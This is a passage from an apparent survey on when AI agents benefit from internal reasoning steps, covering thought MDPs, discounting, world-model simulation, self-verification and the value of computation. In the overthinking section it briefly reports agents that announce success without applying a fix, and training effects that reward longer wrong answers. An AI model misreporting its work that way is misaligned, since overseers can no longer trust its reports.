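Under these assumptions, an optimal policy never takes a thought action. To prove it, suppose that some optimal policy does think when the environment is in s and the thought state is τ. It can't think forever, because that earns 0 and a positive reward is within reach. So after some number k of thoughts it arrives at a thought state τ* and takes an external action. The k thoughts earned nothing and left s alone, so

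v(s, τ) = γᵏ · v(s, τ*).

With γ = 0.9 and three thoughts, the agent gets only 73% of the value it would have had in τ*. But it could have skipped the thoughts and taken the external actions it was going to take from τ*. The environment responds only to external actions, so the same rewards would arrive three steps sooner. That policy has value v(s, τ*), which is more than v(s, τ), so the original policy wasn't optimal.

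The published proof copies only the first external action, but the agent is still in τ afterward, so the new policy has to copy the later actions too. This is always possible if a policy can pair any state with any action, as a lookup table can.

### When learning selects a thought

An agent that is still learning doesn't have the optimal policy, and a thought can improve the one it has. Hanna and Corrado show this for *policy iteration*, an idealised procedure that most model-free algorithms approximate. It alternates between two stages. The first calculates the value of the current policy in every state. The second, policy improvement, picks the best next action in each state, assuming the agent will follow the old policy afterwards.

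On that assumption, an external action a is worth r(s, a) plus γ times the expected value of the next environment state. A thought that leads from τ to τ′ is worth γ · v(s, τ′). Policy improvement selects the thought only if it is worth more than every external action, including the one that the old policy would have taken, which is worth v(s, τ). Therefore

v(s, τ) < γ · v(s, τ′) < v(s, τ′).

By Theorem 5, policy improvement replaces an external action with a thought only if the thought leads to a sub-policy that does better from the same environment state. The agent must already have that sub-policy, so what it can gain from thinking depends on how its policy was set up before learning began.

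For example, suppose that reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and that two sub-policies take equally long to reach it when they succeed, so the discount for the journey can be left out. If the current sub-policy succeeds half the time and the other succeeds 90% of the time, switching with a discount of 0.9 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, against 0.5 for carrying on. Policy improvement will select the thought unless some other external action is worth at least 0.81. If the current sub-policy already succeeds 85% of the time, the agent does better to carry on, because switching is worth only 0.81. The second sub-policy is better in both cases, so the converse of Theorem 5 is false. With a discount of 0.99, switching would be worth 0.891 and would be better than carrying on in both cases.

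In a small example in the paper, policy iteration first produces thinking and then removes it. Ten environment states lie in a row with the goal at the right-hand end. One sub-policy always moves left, and the other always moves right. After one round of policy iteration, an agent that starts with the left-moving sub-policy thinks first, switching to the right-moving one, and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it moves right without thinking when it is close to the goal but still thinks first when it is far away. After ten rounds, it never thinks. The change spreads backwards from the goal because each round looks only one step ahead. If the agent would still have to think in the next state, moving right first only postpones the thought and gains nothing. Once the agent no longer thinks in the next state, moving there directly saves a step.

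If policy improvement selects several thoughts in a row, each must lead to a better sub-policy than the last. With a discount factor of 0.9, each must raise the value by more than a ninth. An agent that starts with a 50% chance of success can have at most six of these thoughts in a row, because a seventh would require a chance of success above 100%.

Hanna and Corrado describe thinking as local policy improvement because it improves what the agent does in its present situation without first changing its policy everywhere. Programs that search ahead before each move in chess or Go also work on the current position. They use a model of the game to predict the results of moves, whereas a thought in this theory doesn't have to predict anything.

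Policy iteration considers every action in every state, but a real agent must find a reward by chance before it can learn from it. Thoughts can help here too. Suppose an untrained agent has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the goal with its current sub-policy and at least a 1 in 10 chance with another. If it takes the thought that switches to the second at least 1 time in 20, it will reach the goal by that route at least 1 time in 200. Hanna and Corrado prove, for environments without randomness, that this kind of advantage lowers an upper bound on a standard measure of how hard a task is to learn. A good sub-policy is little help if the untrained agent almost never switches to it.

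### Discounts and long traces

R1's traces can run to thousands of tokens. With a discount factor of 0.9 per token, a trace of 1,000 tokens would multiply the value of a correct answer by about 10⁻⁴⁶, and no improvement in accuracy could make up for that. But *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that language-model training commonly sets the discount factor to 1. γᵏ is then 1 for every k, so waiting doesn't reduce the value of the answer, and the proof that optimal policies never think no longer works. A policy that thinks before acting can be as good as one that acts at once.

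With no discount, traces can also grow for reasons unrelated to better answers. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, averages its loss over all the tokens in a response. Fatemi and colleagues show that, with the usual settings, a longer response lowers the average loss when the answer is wrong and the reward is negative, while a correct answer with a positive reward favours a shorter response. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four olympiad problems that it consistently failed, so every attempt received a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as the responses got longer. The effect resembles the agent that thinks forever to postpone a penalty, but the averaging causes it here, because postponement gains nothing without a discount. Growing traces are therefore weak evidence that a model has found thoughts that help it.

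Some researchers have put the discount back. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts the reward for correctness to train models to reach correct answers in fewer tokens. In this setting, the discount is equivalent to a small penalty on every step, including thoughts, so it makes thinking less attractive. A penalty on external actions alone encourages delay instead. But *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that performance fell when the discount on correctness was too strong, and that strengthening it made a model give up quickly on approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer.

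### The addition test

Theorem 5 suggests that thinking can emerge in a language model only if some thoughts already raise its chance of a correct answer. Hanna and Corrado tested this by asking eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to add five four-digit numbers. Half the prompts gave only the addition problem, ending with an equals sign, and the other half also included intermediate working. Each model received 1,000 prompts of each kind.

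All eleven models did much better with the working. Their accuracy was at most 7.2% without it and between 28.5% and 96.1% with it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B went from about 5% to 96%.

In the paper's appendix, the prompt for 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850 supplied the correct partial sums 8599, 13536 and 20018, and ended with "20018 + 6850 =". The researchers had done three of the four additions, so the model had to add two numbers instead of five. The test therefore shows that these models can make good use of correct working when they are given it, which is the condition in Theorem 5. It doesn't show that they would write that working themselves or get the partial sums right. A fairer test of their own thinking would measure how often they make errors when they generate the partial sums themselves. Hanna and Corrado also didn't train the models any further, so the experiment doesn't test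 the prediction that reinforcement learning would have led them to think in this way.

### The gridworld

The second experiment does include learning. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a 5 × 5 grid. It can also output A, B or C, which have no effect on the grid. Hanna and Corrado first trained a small transformer to imitate a player that kept outputting A or B at random. The player headed for the bottom right corner after an A and the top left after a B. The model wandered between the two corners, but outputting a letter made it more likely to head for the matching corner.

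They then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent a new task, visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left. The agent earned 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They compared four agents, with and without the earlier training and with and without the letters, and ran each five times.

| Agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Earlier training, letters allowed | Learned much the fastest |
| Earlier training, letters blocked | Began to learn, but needed many more rounds |
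| No earlier training, letters allowed | Did not learn |
| No earlier training, letters blocked | Did not learn |

The letters were useless to an agent that had no skills for them to switch on. This is good evidence for the theory, though on a very small problem. Letters made up about 30% of the best agent's steps at first, but the share fell during training and settled near 15%. The best episodes take 14 steps, so using one letter for each of the two corners comes to about 14%. A trained agent output A, went to the bottom right, then output B and went to the top left.

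The theorem implies that an optimal agent would skip both letters. The agent in the row of ten states eventually stopped thinking, but this agent hadn't by the end of training. If its training used little or no discount, the two extra steps would have had almost no effect on its return.

The agent that couldn't use letters learned more than Hanna and Corrado expected. They found that a run of moves could serve the same purpose as a letter. After moving down two or three times, for example, the agent tended to keep heading for the bottom right corner. The transformer reads its whole history, so its moves changed its internal state as well as its position, whereas an external action in the formal model doesn't change the thought state. Language-model agents are like the transformer here, because their past tool calls stay in the context along with their thoughts.

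Hanna and Corrado leave open where useful thought states would come from in other domains. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) gives one answer for classification. Its agent starts by giving every label the same probability, then revises its prediction over several steps. A recurrent network carries a thought state from each step to the next.

### Networks that need the steps

The theorem that optimal policies never think is consistent with the results showing that transformers need intermediate tokens to solve some problems. The theorem allows any policy that a table could hold, and its proof replaces thinking with the action the agent would have taken afterwards. A real network has a fixed number of layers, so it can implement the resulting policy only if it can work out that action in a single pass.

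Suppose a network has to track five objects through 30 rearrangements and can only guess the final order if it answers immediately. It will be right 1 time in 120, so its answer is worth about 0.008. If it writes down the order after each rearrangement and makes no mistakes, its answer is worth 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042, with a discount of 0.9 per rearrangement. That is about five times as much, so the best policy available to this network includes thinking, and further training won't change that. Hanna and Corrado mention limited capacity only as a subject for future work, but it may be the main reason language models keep thinking after training.

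In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, extra time to think seems to have both temporary and lasting benefits. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that making a recurrent network pause for six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. After about 200 million steps, it slowly shrank on medium levels but held steady on hard ones. Perhaps the network learned to solve medium levels without the pause, as the agent in the row of ten states learned to do without its thought. The hard levels may still have needed more computation than the network could do without pausing.

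### Thinker: a fixed number of imagined steps

An agent can also learn what to think about without having to learn whether to think. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) gives an agent a learned model of its environment and makes it take a fixed number of imagined steps before every real one, 19 in most experiments. In each imagined step, the agent tries an action in the model, sees the predicted result, and chooses whether to continue from there or return to its real position. It receives a summary of how its imagined routes turned out, then chooses a real action.

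Imagined steps earn no reward, as in a thought MDP. Each of the 20 steps has a discount of γ^(1/20), so together they discount future reward exactly as much as one ordinary step. The agent can't skip them, so it can't gain by thinking less. Hanna and Corrado therefore describe the agent as learning how to think rather than when.

After 50 million frames of training on Sokoban, the agent solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without imagined steps. Nine imagined steps worked as well as 19. On 57 Atari games, the agent's median score was 261% of the human benchmark with imagined steps and 102% without them. The gains were especially large in shooting games, where it probably helps to predict the paths of fast-moving objects. Imagined steps didn't seem to help in Q\*bert, because the player makes a real choice only once every five or more actions and the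 agent could look only five actions ahead.

Chung and colleagues also describe their agent's planning as a learned form of policy improvement. The agent starts with a base policy that suggests promising moves, then uses imagined steps to find better ones. The base policy then learns to imitate the improved choices. When the researchers removed the base policy, its value estimates and the summaries of earlier routes together, the agent failed to learn to plan even though it had a memory. This fits Hanna and Corrado's claim that thinking needs something useful to start from, though Thinker's agent learns its base policy as it goes instead of receiving it from earlier training.

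Chung and colleagues list the fixed number of steps as a limitation, along with the heavy computation it requires. Later systems leave the choice to the agent. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), a language-model agent decides at each turn whether to begin its output with a plan, and training penalizes it for the tokens the plan uses. In *To Think or Not to Think*, Li et al. (2025) trained models that handle both images and text and let them choose whether to reason before answering. Each model settled into either thinking or not thinking, depending on its capability, and performed about as well as, or better than, models trained to always think or never think.

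## Does planning and checking before acting improve results?

An agent can use its internal steps to choose a plan, predict what an action will do, or check an action before taking it. The records agent did all three before it deleted anything. Researchers have mostly tested these uses separately, and the results differ a good deal.

### Choosing a plan

In 2022, Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with an agent that only acted. Both agents used Google's PaLM-540B language model, which learned each method from a few worked examples in its prompt. The acting-only agent got the same examples with the thoughts deleted. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as examining a piece of paper under a desk lamp, the agents played 134 new games. The best of six ReAct prompts solved 71% and the worst solved 48%, while the best acting-only prompt solved 45%. Without thoughts, the agent often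 lost track of what it had done or failed to break the task into parts. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, thoughts raised the share of fully correct purchases from 30.1% to 40.0%. Human experts reached 59.6%.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that planning explains these results. Based on its experiments, it attributes ReAct's performance in ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples and the task, and it finds that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, can lower that performance. Deleting the thoughts lowered PaLM's score, so they evidently helped, but they may have made the examples easier to copy rather than helped the model plan.

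Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) describes a later test of a tool made only for thinking. The model can call the tool with a thought as its input, and the surrounding program just adds the thought to a log. The description given to the model states that the tool "will not obtain new information or change the database".

Anthropic tested a "think" tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, where an agent deals with simulated customers, follows a company's policy and makes changes in its database. In the airline version, the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about airline requests raised the single-attempt success rate from 37.0% to 57.0%. The tool alone also beat the baseline but fell well short of 57.0%, so a good part of the gain may have come from telling the model what to think about. Anthropic did not test the examples without the tool. In the retail version, which has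 a simpler policy, the tool alone raised the success rate from 78.3% to 81.2%.

Anthropic found no improvement on tasks that needed only one tool call or several independent ones, or on tasks with few rules to follow. In December 2025, it added a note recommending extended thinking instead of the tool in most cases. In this mode, Claude reasons at length before it responds, and Anthropic said the mode had improved since its release.

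### Predicting what an action will do

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a web agent called WebDreamer. At each step, a language model proposes several actions, such as clicking a link, and discards the irrelevant ones. A model then describes how each remaining action would change the page. This model is the *world model*, a term for anything that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A language model scores each prediction 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 if the action looks wrong. The program averages several scores for each action and executes the action with the highest average.

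The baseline chose actions without simulating them. Gu and colleagues call it reactive, but they use that word for any agent that doesn't simulate or search, including ReAct. The table gives success rates for the baseline and for WebDreamer with three world models.

| Test | Tasks | No simulation | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dreamer-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
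| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | 19.2% | 24.0% |

With GPT-4o, simulation helped on all three tests. The gain on Mind2Web-Live was only five tasks, which could be luck, but the agreement between the tests is more convincing. With Qwen2-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model, the agent did slightly worse than the baseline on two of the three tests. Training that same model on 3.1 million recorded web interactions produced Dreamer-7B, which recovered most of the benefit. Simulation therefore helped when the predictions were good enough.

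Gu and colleagues also had the model score each action directly, without predicting the resulting page. This gained only a little over the baseline, so the predictions mattered. Predicting two or three steps ahead did worse than predicting one. The model tended to generate useful next actions that the predicted page wouldn't offer, and after a few such steps every sequence of actions looked promising.

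Later designs build on this. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) also simulates one step ahead, and when a judge has little confidence in any of the candidate actions, the agent proposes new ones using the judge's reasons. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) records several actions from the same page and the pages they lead to. These data are useful because a prediction helps an agent choose only if it distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

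More accurate predictions don't guarantee better choices, however. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with a simulator that was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were always correct. The agent could try any action there before acting. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake on a grid, finding a place in a simulated building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. With the simulator, GPT-5's average success rate rose from 47% to 48% and GPT-5-mini's from 41% to 43%. One model stayed the same and the other six got worse. Llama 4 Maverick, which used the simulator in nearly every task, fell from 35% to 27%.

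Some scores improved, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 went from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, though it used the simulator in only about a fifth of all tasks. When Qian and colleagues told the models to simulate before every action, performance dropped further. Agents got stuck in loops, planned repeatedly without moving, or misread the simulated result. Part of the loss may come from the published algorithm, which counts simulated steps towards the same limit as real ones, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer moves left.

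WebDreamer benefited more from imperfect predictions than most of these agents did from perfect ones. The tasks and models differ, but so does how much the agent has to decide. WebDreamer's program always simulates several candidate actions and takes the highest-scoring one, whereas Qian and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what to simulate and how to interpret the result. In visual question-answering tests, the models often simulated a single guess to try to confirm it. Qian and colleagues suggest having the agent propose several possibilities and compare them, which is close to what WebDreamer does.

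### What a checker can achieve

Suppose an agent produces 100 candidate actions, of which 40 are right. A checker that passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones will pass 36 right and 12 wrong, so 75% of the actions it passes are right, up from 40% before checking. If the checker passes 60% of the wrong ones instead, it will pass 36 right and 36 wrong, so only 50% of the actions it passes are right.

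In general, if a share p of the candidates is right and the checker passes right ones at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, then

P(right | passed) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

A pass from the checker multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by t/f. The better checker has a ratio of 4.5, which turns odds of 40 to 60 into 3 to 1, or 75%. On a hard task where only 5% of candidates are right, a candidate that passes the same checker is right only about 19% of the time.

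Producing more candidates doesn't make a candidate that passes the check more likely to be right. The better checker passes 48% of candidates, so an agent that produces five will get at least one through about 96% of the time. But a candidate that passes is still right only 75% of the time, assuming that each candidate is equally likely to be right and that the checker's errors are independent. A second checker with the same rates would raise this to 93%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, which is unlikely if both checks use the same model.

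Every extra attempt helps if the checker never passes a wrong one. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, five attempts will include a right one 92% of the time, and the checker will find it.

### When a language model checks its own work

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 solve puzzles and check its own answers. When GPT-4 rejected an answer, they added its criticism to the prompt for the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. They also ran the loop with an outside verifier, an ordinary program whose verdicts are always correct. The puzzles were the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), graph colouring (giving connected points different colours), Blocksworld (stacking blocks) and Mystery Blocksworld (the same problem with the names disguised). Each row of the table covers 100 problems.

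| Task | First answer | GPT-4 checks | Verifier reports first error | Verifier, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Checking its own work helped GPT-4 only in Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, self-checking changed the result by two problems, but the verifier's advantage was far too large to be due to chance.

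Stechly and colleagues also measured the checker separately, and their counts fit the formula above. GPT-4 checked 4,100 proposed solutions to the Game of 24, a quarter of them right. It passed 816 right ones and 320 wrong ones, so 72% of the solutions it passed were right. In graph colouring, it passed only 5 of 118 right solutions and 25 of 382 wrong ones. Of the colourings it passed, 17% were right, compared with 24% of all those it checked, so GPT-4's approval was evidence that a colouring was wrong.

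The Game of 24 checker was good enough that the loop should have scored well above 5% if each retry had been a fresh attempt. But the prompt for each retry included failed answers and GPT-4's often mistaken criticisms of them. In graph colouring, the criticisms mentioned connections that didn't exist. GPT-4 may also have been a worse judge of its own answers than of the test solutions.

The outside verifier helped mainly by recognising correct answers. Most of the improvement came from asking GPT-4 the same question again until the verifier accepted an answer. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the detail of the feedback made little difference, but Blocksworld looks like an exception. Its success rate was 60% when the verifier only marked answers right or wrong, and 87% when it also identified the first error.

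Few real tasks come with a verifier that is always right. Kambhampati argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that the lack of one has made self-checking look better than it is, because nobody can prove a model's criticism of an essay wrong. A verifier that reliably catches only one kind of mistake can still be useful. For the records agent, a short program could block the deletion if any selected customer has a current renewal.

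GPT-4 is an old model, so its error rates are weak evidence of how well newer models check their work. A more recent paper on planning, *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), reports that specific error messages from an outside checker occasionally helped fix a nearly correct plan, but not reliably. Its method instead trains a model on plans that the checker has accepted.

### Thinking instead of looking

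In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents that reason about their environment instead of interacting with it. They ran models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that agents fix by reading code, editing it and running tests. They collected about 4,000 trajectories, which are full records of an agent's actions and the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each trajectory for overthinking from 0 to 10, without being told whether the fix had worked. Four experts scored 20 of the trajectories by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

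The scoring instructions describe three kinds of failure:

- *Analysis paralysis*: the agent makes ever longer plans and carries out little of them.
- *Rogue actions*: after an error, the agent issues several actions at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- *Premature disengagement*: the agent stops because it expects that its fix works, or that no fix will, and doesn't check.

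Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. For each additional point, the share of problems solved was 7.9 percentage points lower among models trained to reason at length and 15.9 percentage points lower among other models. The reasoning models also scored higher on average, 3.5 against 2.2.

These are correlations, and they could have other explanations. Smaller models tended to get higher scores, and small models solve fewer problems anyway. The score also partly measures failure itself. In one example from the instructions, an agent gets a 10 for announcing success without applying its fix, which guarantees that it fails. In another, an agent that applies the same failed fix three times gets a 0 because it waits for the result each time.

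The overthinking score doesn't measure how much an agent thinks. OpenAI's o1 averaged a slightly lower score at its high reasoning setting than at its low one (2.4 against 2.8), and it solved more problems at the high setting (29.1% against 21.0%).

Comparing runs of the same model gives stronger evidence, since it rules out differences in ability between models. Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice on each problem at the low reasoning setting and kept the run with the lower overthinking score. This method solved 27.3% of the problems for $800, compared with $1,400 for one run at the high setting. With three runs, it solved 30.3% for $1,200. The $800 and $1,200 are exactly two and three times the $400 for a single low-setting run, so they seem to leave out the cost of scoring.

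The way an agent calls its tools also matters. When o1 used its built-in format for tool calls, its score fell from 2.4 to 1.1 and the share of problems it solved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Some of what looked like a preference for reasoning may have been trouble with the interface. But Cuadron and colleagues note that the same change brought a much smaller gain on another benchmark, from 36% to 41%.

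Qian and colleagues, who didn't use this score, found that over-planning and loops were common among the failures of a group of models that included the later GPT-5. This suggests that the problem persisted after the models Cuadron and colleagues tested, though it doesn't show how often the newest models have it.

### What simulation cannot supply

Cuadron and colleagues point out that even an agent with unlimited time to think can't get past the gaps in its model of the world. A little probability shows why. Let F be a fact about the environment, I everything the agent has observed and remembers, and Z the result of a simulation that the agent runs in its head. The agent computes Z from I, perhaps with some random numbers, so

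P(F | I, Z) = P(F | I).

Suppose the company has two tables with similar names, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to hold the renewals. The probability should stay at 50% however long the agent simulates, but one read-only query would show which table holds them.

The equation describes a perfect reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows, but real agents haven't, so they can learn something by thinking. For example, the records agent had seen both tables before it realised what they implied together. Deliberation is most useful when the agent has the facts but hasn't yet worked out what follows from them.

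Qian and colleagues' simulator differs because it contains facts about the environment that the agent may not have. Using it is more like trying an action on a copy of the environment than imagining the result.

Yao and colleagues found both a benefit and drawbacks to letting a model search Wikipedia on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In samples of failures they examined by hand, 56% involved invented facts or reasoning when the model could only reason, and none did when it could also search. But reasoning errors caused 47% of the failures with search, compared with 16% without, and unhelpful search results caused another 23% of the failures with search. The model answered 27.4% of the questions correctly with search and 29.4% without.

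On FEVER, a fact-checking test, combining majority voting with ReAct worked better than using either alone. The model reasoned through each claim 21 times and used ReAct to search Wikipedia only if no answer got at least half the votes, since disagreement among its answers was a rough sign that it lacked a fact. The combination was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 60.4% for majority voting alone and 60.9% for ReAct alone.

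### When a mistake cannot be undone

The WebDreamer tests included a third agent that used *tree search*, which means it followed several routes through the real pages of a test website and went back when one looked bad. It solved 26.2% of the VisualWebArena tasks, slightly more than the 23.6% solved with simulation. On the classified-ads site, though, it took about 750 seconds per task, compared with 184 for simulation and 68 for the baseline.

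To go back, this agent had to reset the website and repeat its earlier actions. An agent can do that on a test site, but it can't reset Amazon after placing an order. Gu and colleagues give this as a main reason to simulate actions before taking them, and *R-WoM* (2025) makes the same case for agents that operate a computer.

The value of checking before acting depends on the cost of a mistake. The checker in the earlier example reduces the chance that an executed action is wrong from 60% to 25%. That saves an average of $350 per action if a wrong action costs $1,000 to fix, but only 3.5 cents if it costs ten cents to fix. In the second case, skipping the check would also let the agent see the action's actual result.

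Internal checking is most useful when an action can't be undone, the agent's model of the environment is accurate, and the checker misses few mistakes. Trying a step is better when it takes little time or effort, can be reversed, and would supply a fact the agent lacks. For example, a programmer who can run a test in two seconds has little reason to spend ten minutes predicting its result.

Many tasks call for both gathering information and reasoning before acting. The records agent's deletion may be permanent, but counting the affected rows takes little effort, so the agent should count them first and then reason about the result. More thinking offers little protection when the action is permanent, the model is poor, and the checker is unreliable. Changing the action is safer in that case. The agent could mark the records as deleted but leave them in place for a month, or ask a person who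 knows where the company keeps its renewals.

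## When is another step of thinking worth its cost?

A long reasoning trace adds to the bill for running an agent, because providers usually charge for hosted language models by the token. It also delays the action, which annoys anyone waiting and does more harm if the environment changes in the meantime. And an agent that keeps replanning can behave erratically, because it drops each plan before it has had time to work.

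Another step is worth taking if it improves the agent's choice enough to justify the time and compute it uses. The *value of computation* measures this net benefit.

### The value of one step

Suppose an agent has two options. Option A gives a reward of 5 for certain. Option B gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 4. If the agent chooses now, it should take A.

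Suppose also that the agent already has the facts that settle whether B will pay, and only needs to work out what follows from them. In 40% of cases, perfect deliberation would lead it to find that B pays, and it would take the 10. In the other 60%, it would take the 5. Its average payoff would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, so perfect deliberation adds 2.

A real reasoning step is sometimes wrong. If it is right 80% of the time, whether or not B succeeds, it favours B with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. When it favours B, B succeeds about 73% of the time and is worth about 7.3, so the agent takes B. When it favours A, B is worth only about 1.4, so the agent takes A. The agent's average payoff is then 6, which is 1 more than without the step.

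The value of computation also subtracts the cost:

value of computation = expected value of the best action after the step − value of the best action now − cost of the step.

If the 80% step costs 0.3, its value is 6 − 5 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the agent should take it. If it costs 1.2, its value is −0.2, and the agent should act at once.

In this example, a step with accuracy a adds 5a − 3 if a is at least 0.6. A step with accuracy between 0.5 and 0.6 adds nothing, because even when it favours B, B is still worth less than 5 and the agent takes A anyway. Thinking is useful only if some result would change the action. Before the cost is subtracted, the value of a step can't be negative for an agent that knows how accurate its steps are, because it can ignore any result that doesn't help.

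The idea of valuing computation grew out of Ronald Howard's work in the 1960s on what a piece of information is worth to someone making a decision. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the change as a move from external information to information that comes from thinking. Russell and Subramanian report that in 1971 the statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility with the costs of deliberation included. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of computation in 1991.

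### Stopping too early

A single 60% step adds nothing, because even when it favours B, the probability that B pays is only 50%, which makes B worth 5, the same as A. But if two independent 60% steps both favour B, that probability rises to 60% and B is worth 6, so the agent gains 1 by choosing B over A. Both steps favour B with probability 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, so together they add 0.24 on average.

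Suppose each step lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1. An agent that judges one step at a time values the first at −0.1, so it acts at once. An agent that takes both steps does 0.04 better on average than one that acts at once. It can do better still by taking the second step only if the first favours B, since otherwise no second result could make B the better option. It then takes 1.48 steps on average, which lowers its payoff by 0.148, and does 0.092 better than acting at once.

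*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) states that the one-step rule assumes the agent will never think again after the present step. The rule therefore leaves out whatever later steps could add. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an official deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation of the damage to a city may never be enough to justify leaving people there, but two or more could be. The one-step rule is optimal if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. The example with 80% steps also fails this condition. The first step adds 1, a second adds 0.16, and a third adds 0.32. The third adds more than the second because it can break a tie.

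### Reasoning as an MDP

To look further ahead, an agent can treat its own reasoning as a sequence of choices. Callaway and colleagues use a *metalevel MDP*, which has the same parts as an ordinary MDP but describes what happens inside the agent:

- A state is a belief, such as the probability that B pays.
- An action is either a computation or a special action that ends deliberation.
- The transition probabilities describe how a computation changes the belief. A 60% step moves the probability from 0.4 to 0.5 with probability 0.48, and to about 0.31 otherwise.
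- Each computation has a reward of minus its cost. Ending deliberation has a reward equal to the expected value of the best action under the current belief, which here is 5 or ten times the probability, whichever is larger.

Like a thought MDP, this model assumes that thinking does not change the environment. But each computation carries a direct penalty, whereas in Hanna and Corrado's model the only penalty for a thought is the delay.

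The full value of a computation is the expected improvement from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved. If the agent may take at most two 60% steps, the first has a full value of 0.092, although its one-step value is −0.1. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) gives the resulting rule that the agent should stop and take the action that now looks best when no available computation has a positive value.

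Calculating the full value usually takes too long, so Callaway and colleagues estimate it. If more computation never makes the decision worse on average, the benefit of thinking lies between the benefit of one step followed by action and the benefit of perfect information. For a 60% step in the example, these limits are 0 and 2. The estimate is a weighted average of such limits minus a multiple of the cost, and the method learns the weights by trial and error.

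They tested it on a task in which an agent predicts one of two outcomes and can first buy up to 29 pieces of evidence. The agent gets 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The learned rule came within about 5% of the optimal policy at every cost they tried. Where the optimal policy bought more than one piece of evidence, the learned rule beat the one-step rule by 20% on average. The one-step rule does badly because it stops after one piece, however little the next one costs. If the agent starts with no idea how likely either outcome is, the first piece raises its expected reward from 0 to a third. The second adds nothing on average, because it either confirms the prediction the agent would have made or leaves the agent undecided.

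When the penalty for gathering evidence was high, the one-step value accounted for essentially all of the true value of computation. The one-step value leaves out later steps, which makes no difference when only one step is worth taking.

### Deciding whether to think is also thinking

Working out the value of a step takes effort, deciding whether that effort is worthwhile takes more effort, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian observe that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original decision, so a complete solution is seldom useful.

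An agent can gain from even a rough estimate of whether more thinking will help. Suppose thinking adds 1 to the value of half of an agent's decisions, adds nothing to the other half, and takes effort worth 0.3 each time. An agent that never thinks gains 0, and one that always thinks gains an average of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per decision. An agent that could tell the two kinds of decision apart would think only when it helped, and gain an average of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Telling them apart is therefore worth at most 0.15 per decision, and if it takes more effort than that, the agent should think every time without first deciding whether to. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* makes a similar point about planning programs, where rough one-step estimates of the value of computation have done better than no estimate.

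In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm studied how hard it can be to find the exact answer. They proved results about three problems for agents with a fixed amount of time to deliberate.

In the first, an agent divides its time among several tasks. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a newspaper company has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much it would save in each city for any amount of computing time. It should spend three hours on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With a sixth hour, it should instead spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. It becomes easy if returns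 on time diminish steadily in every city, but Conitzer and Sandholm point out that real algorithms often need time to set up before they improve anything.

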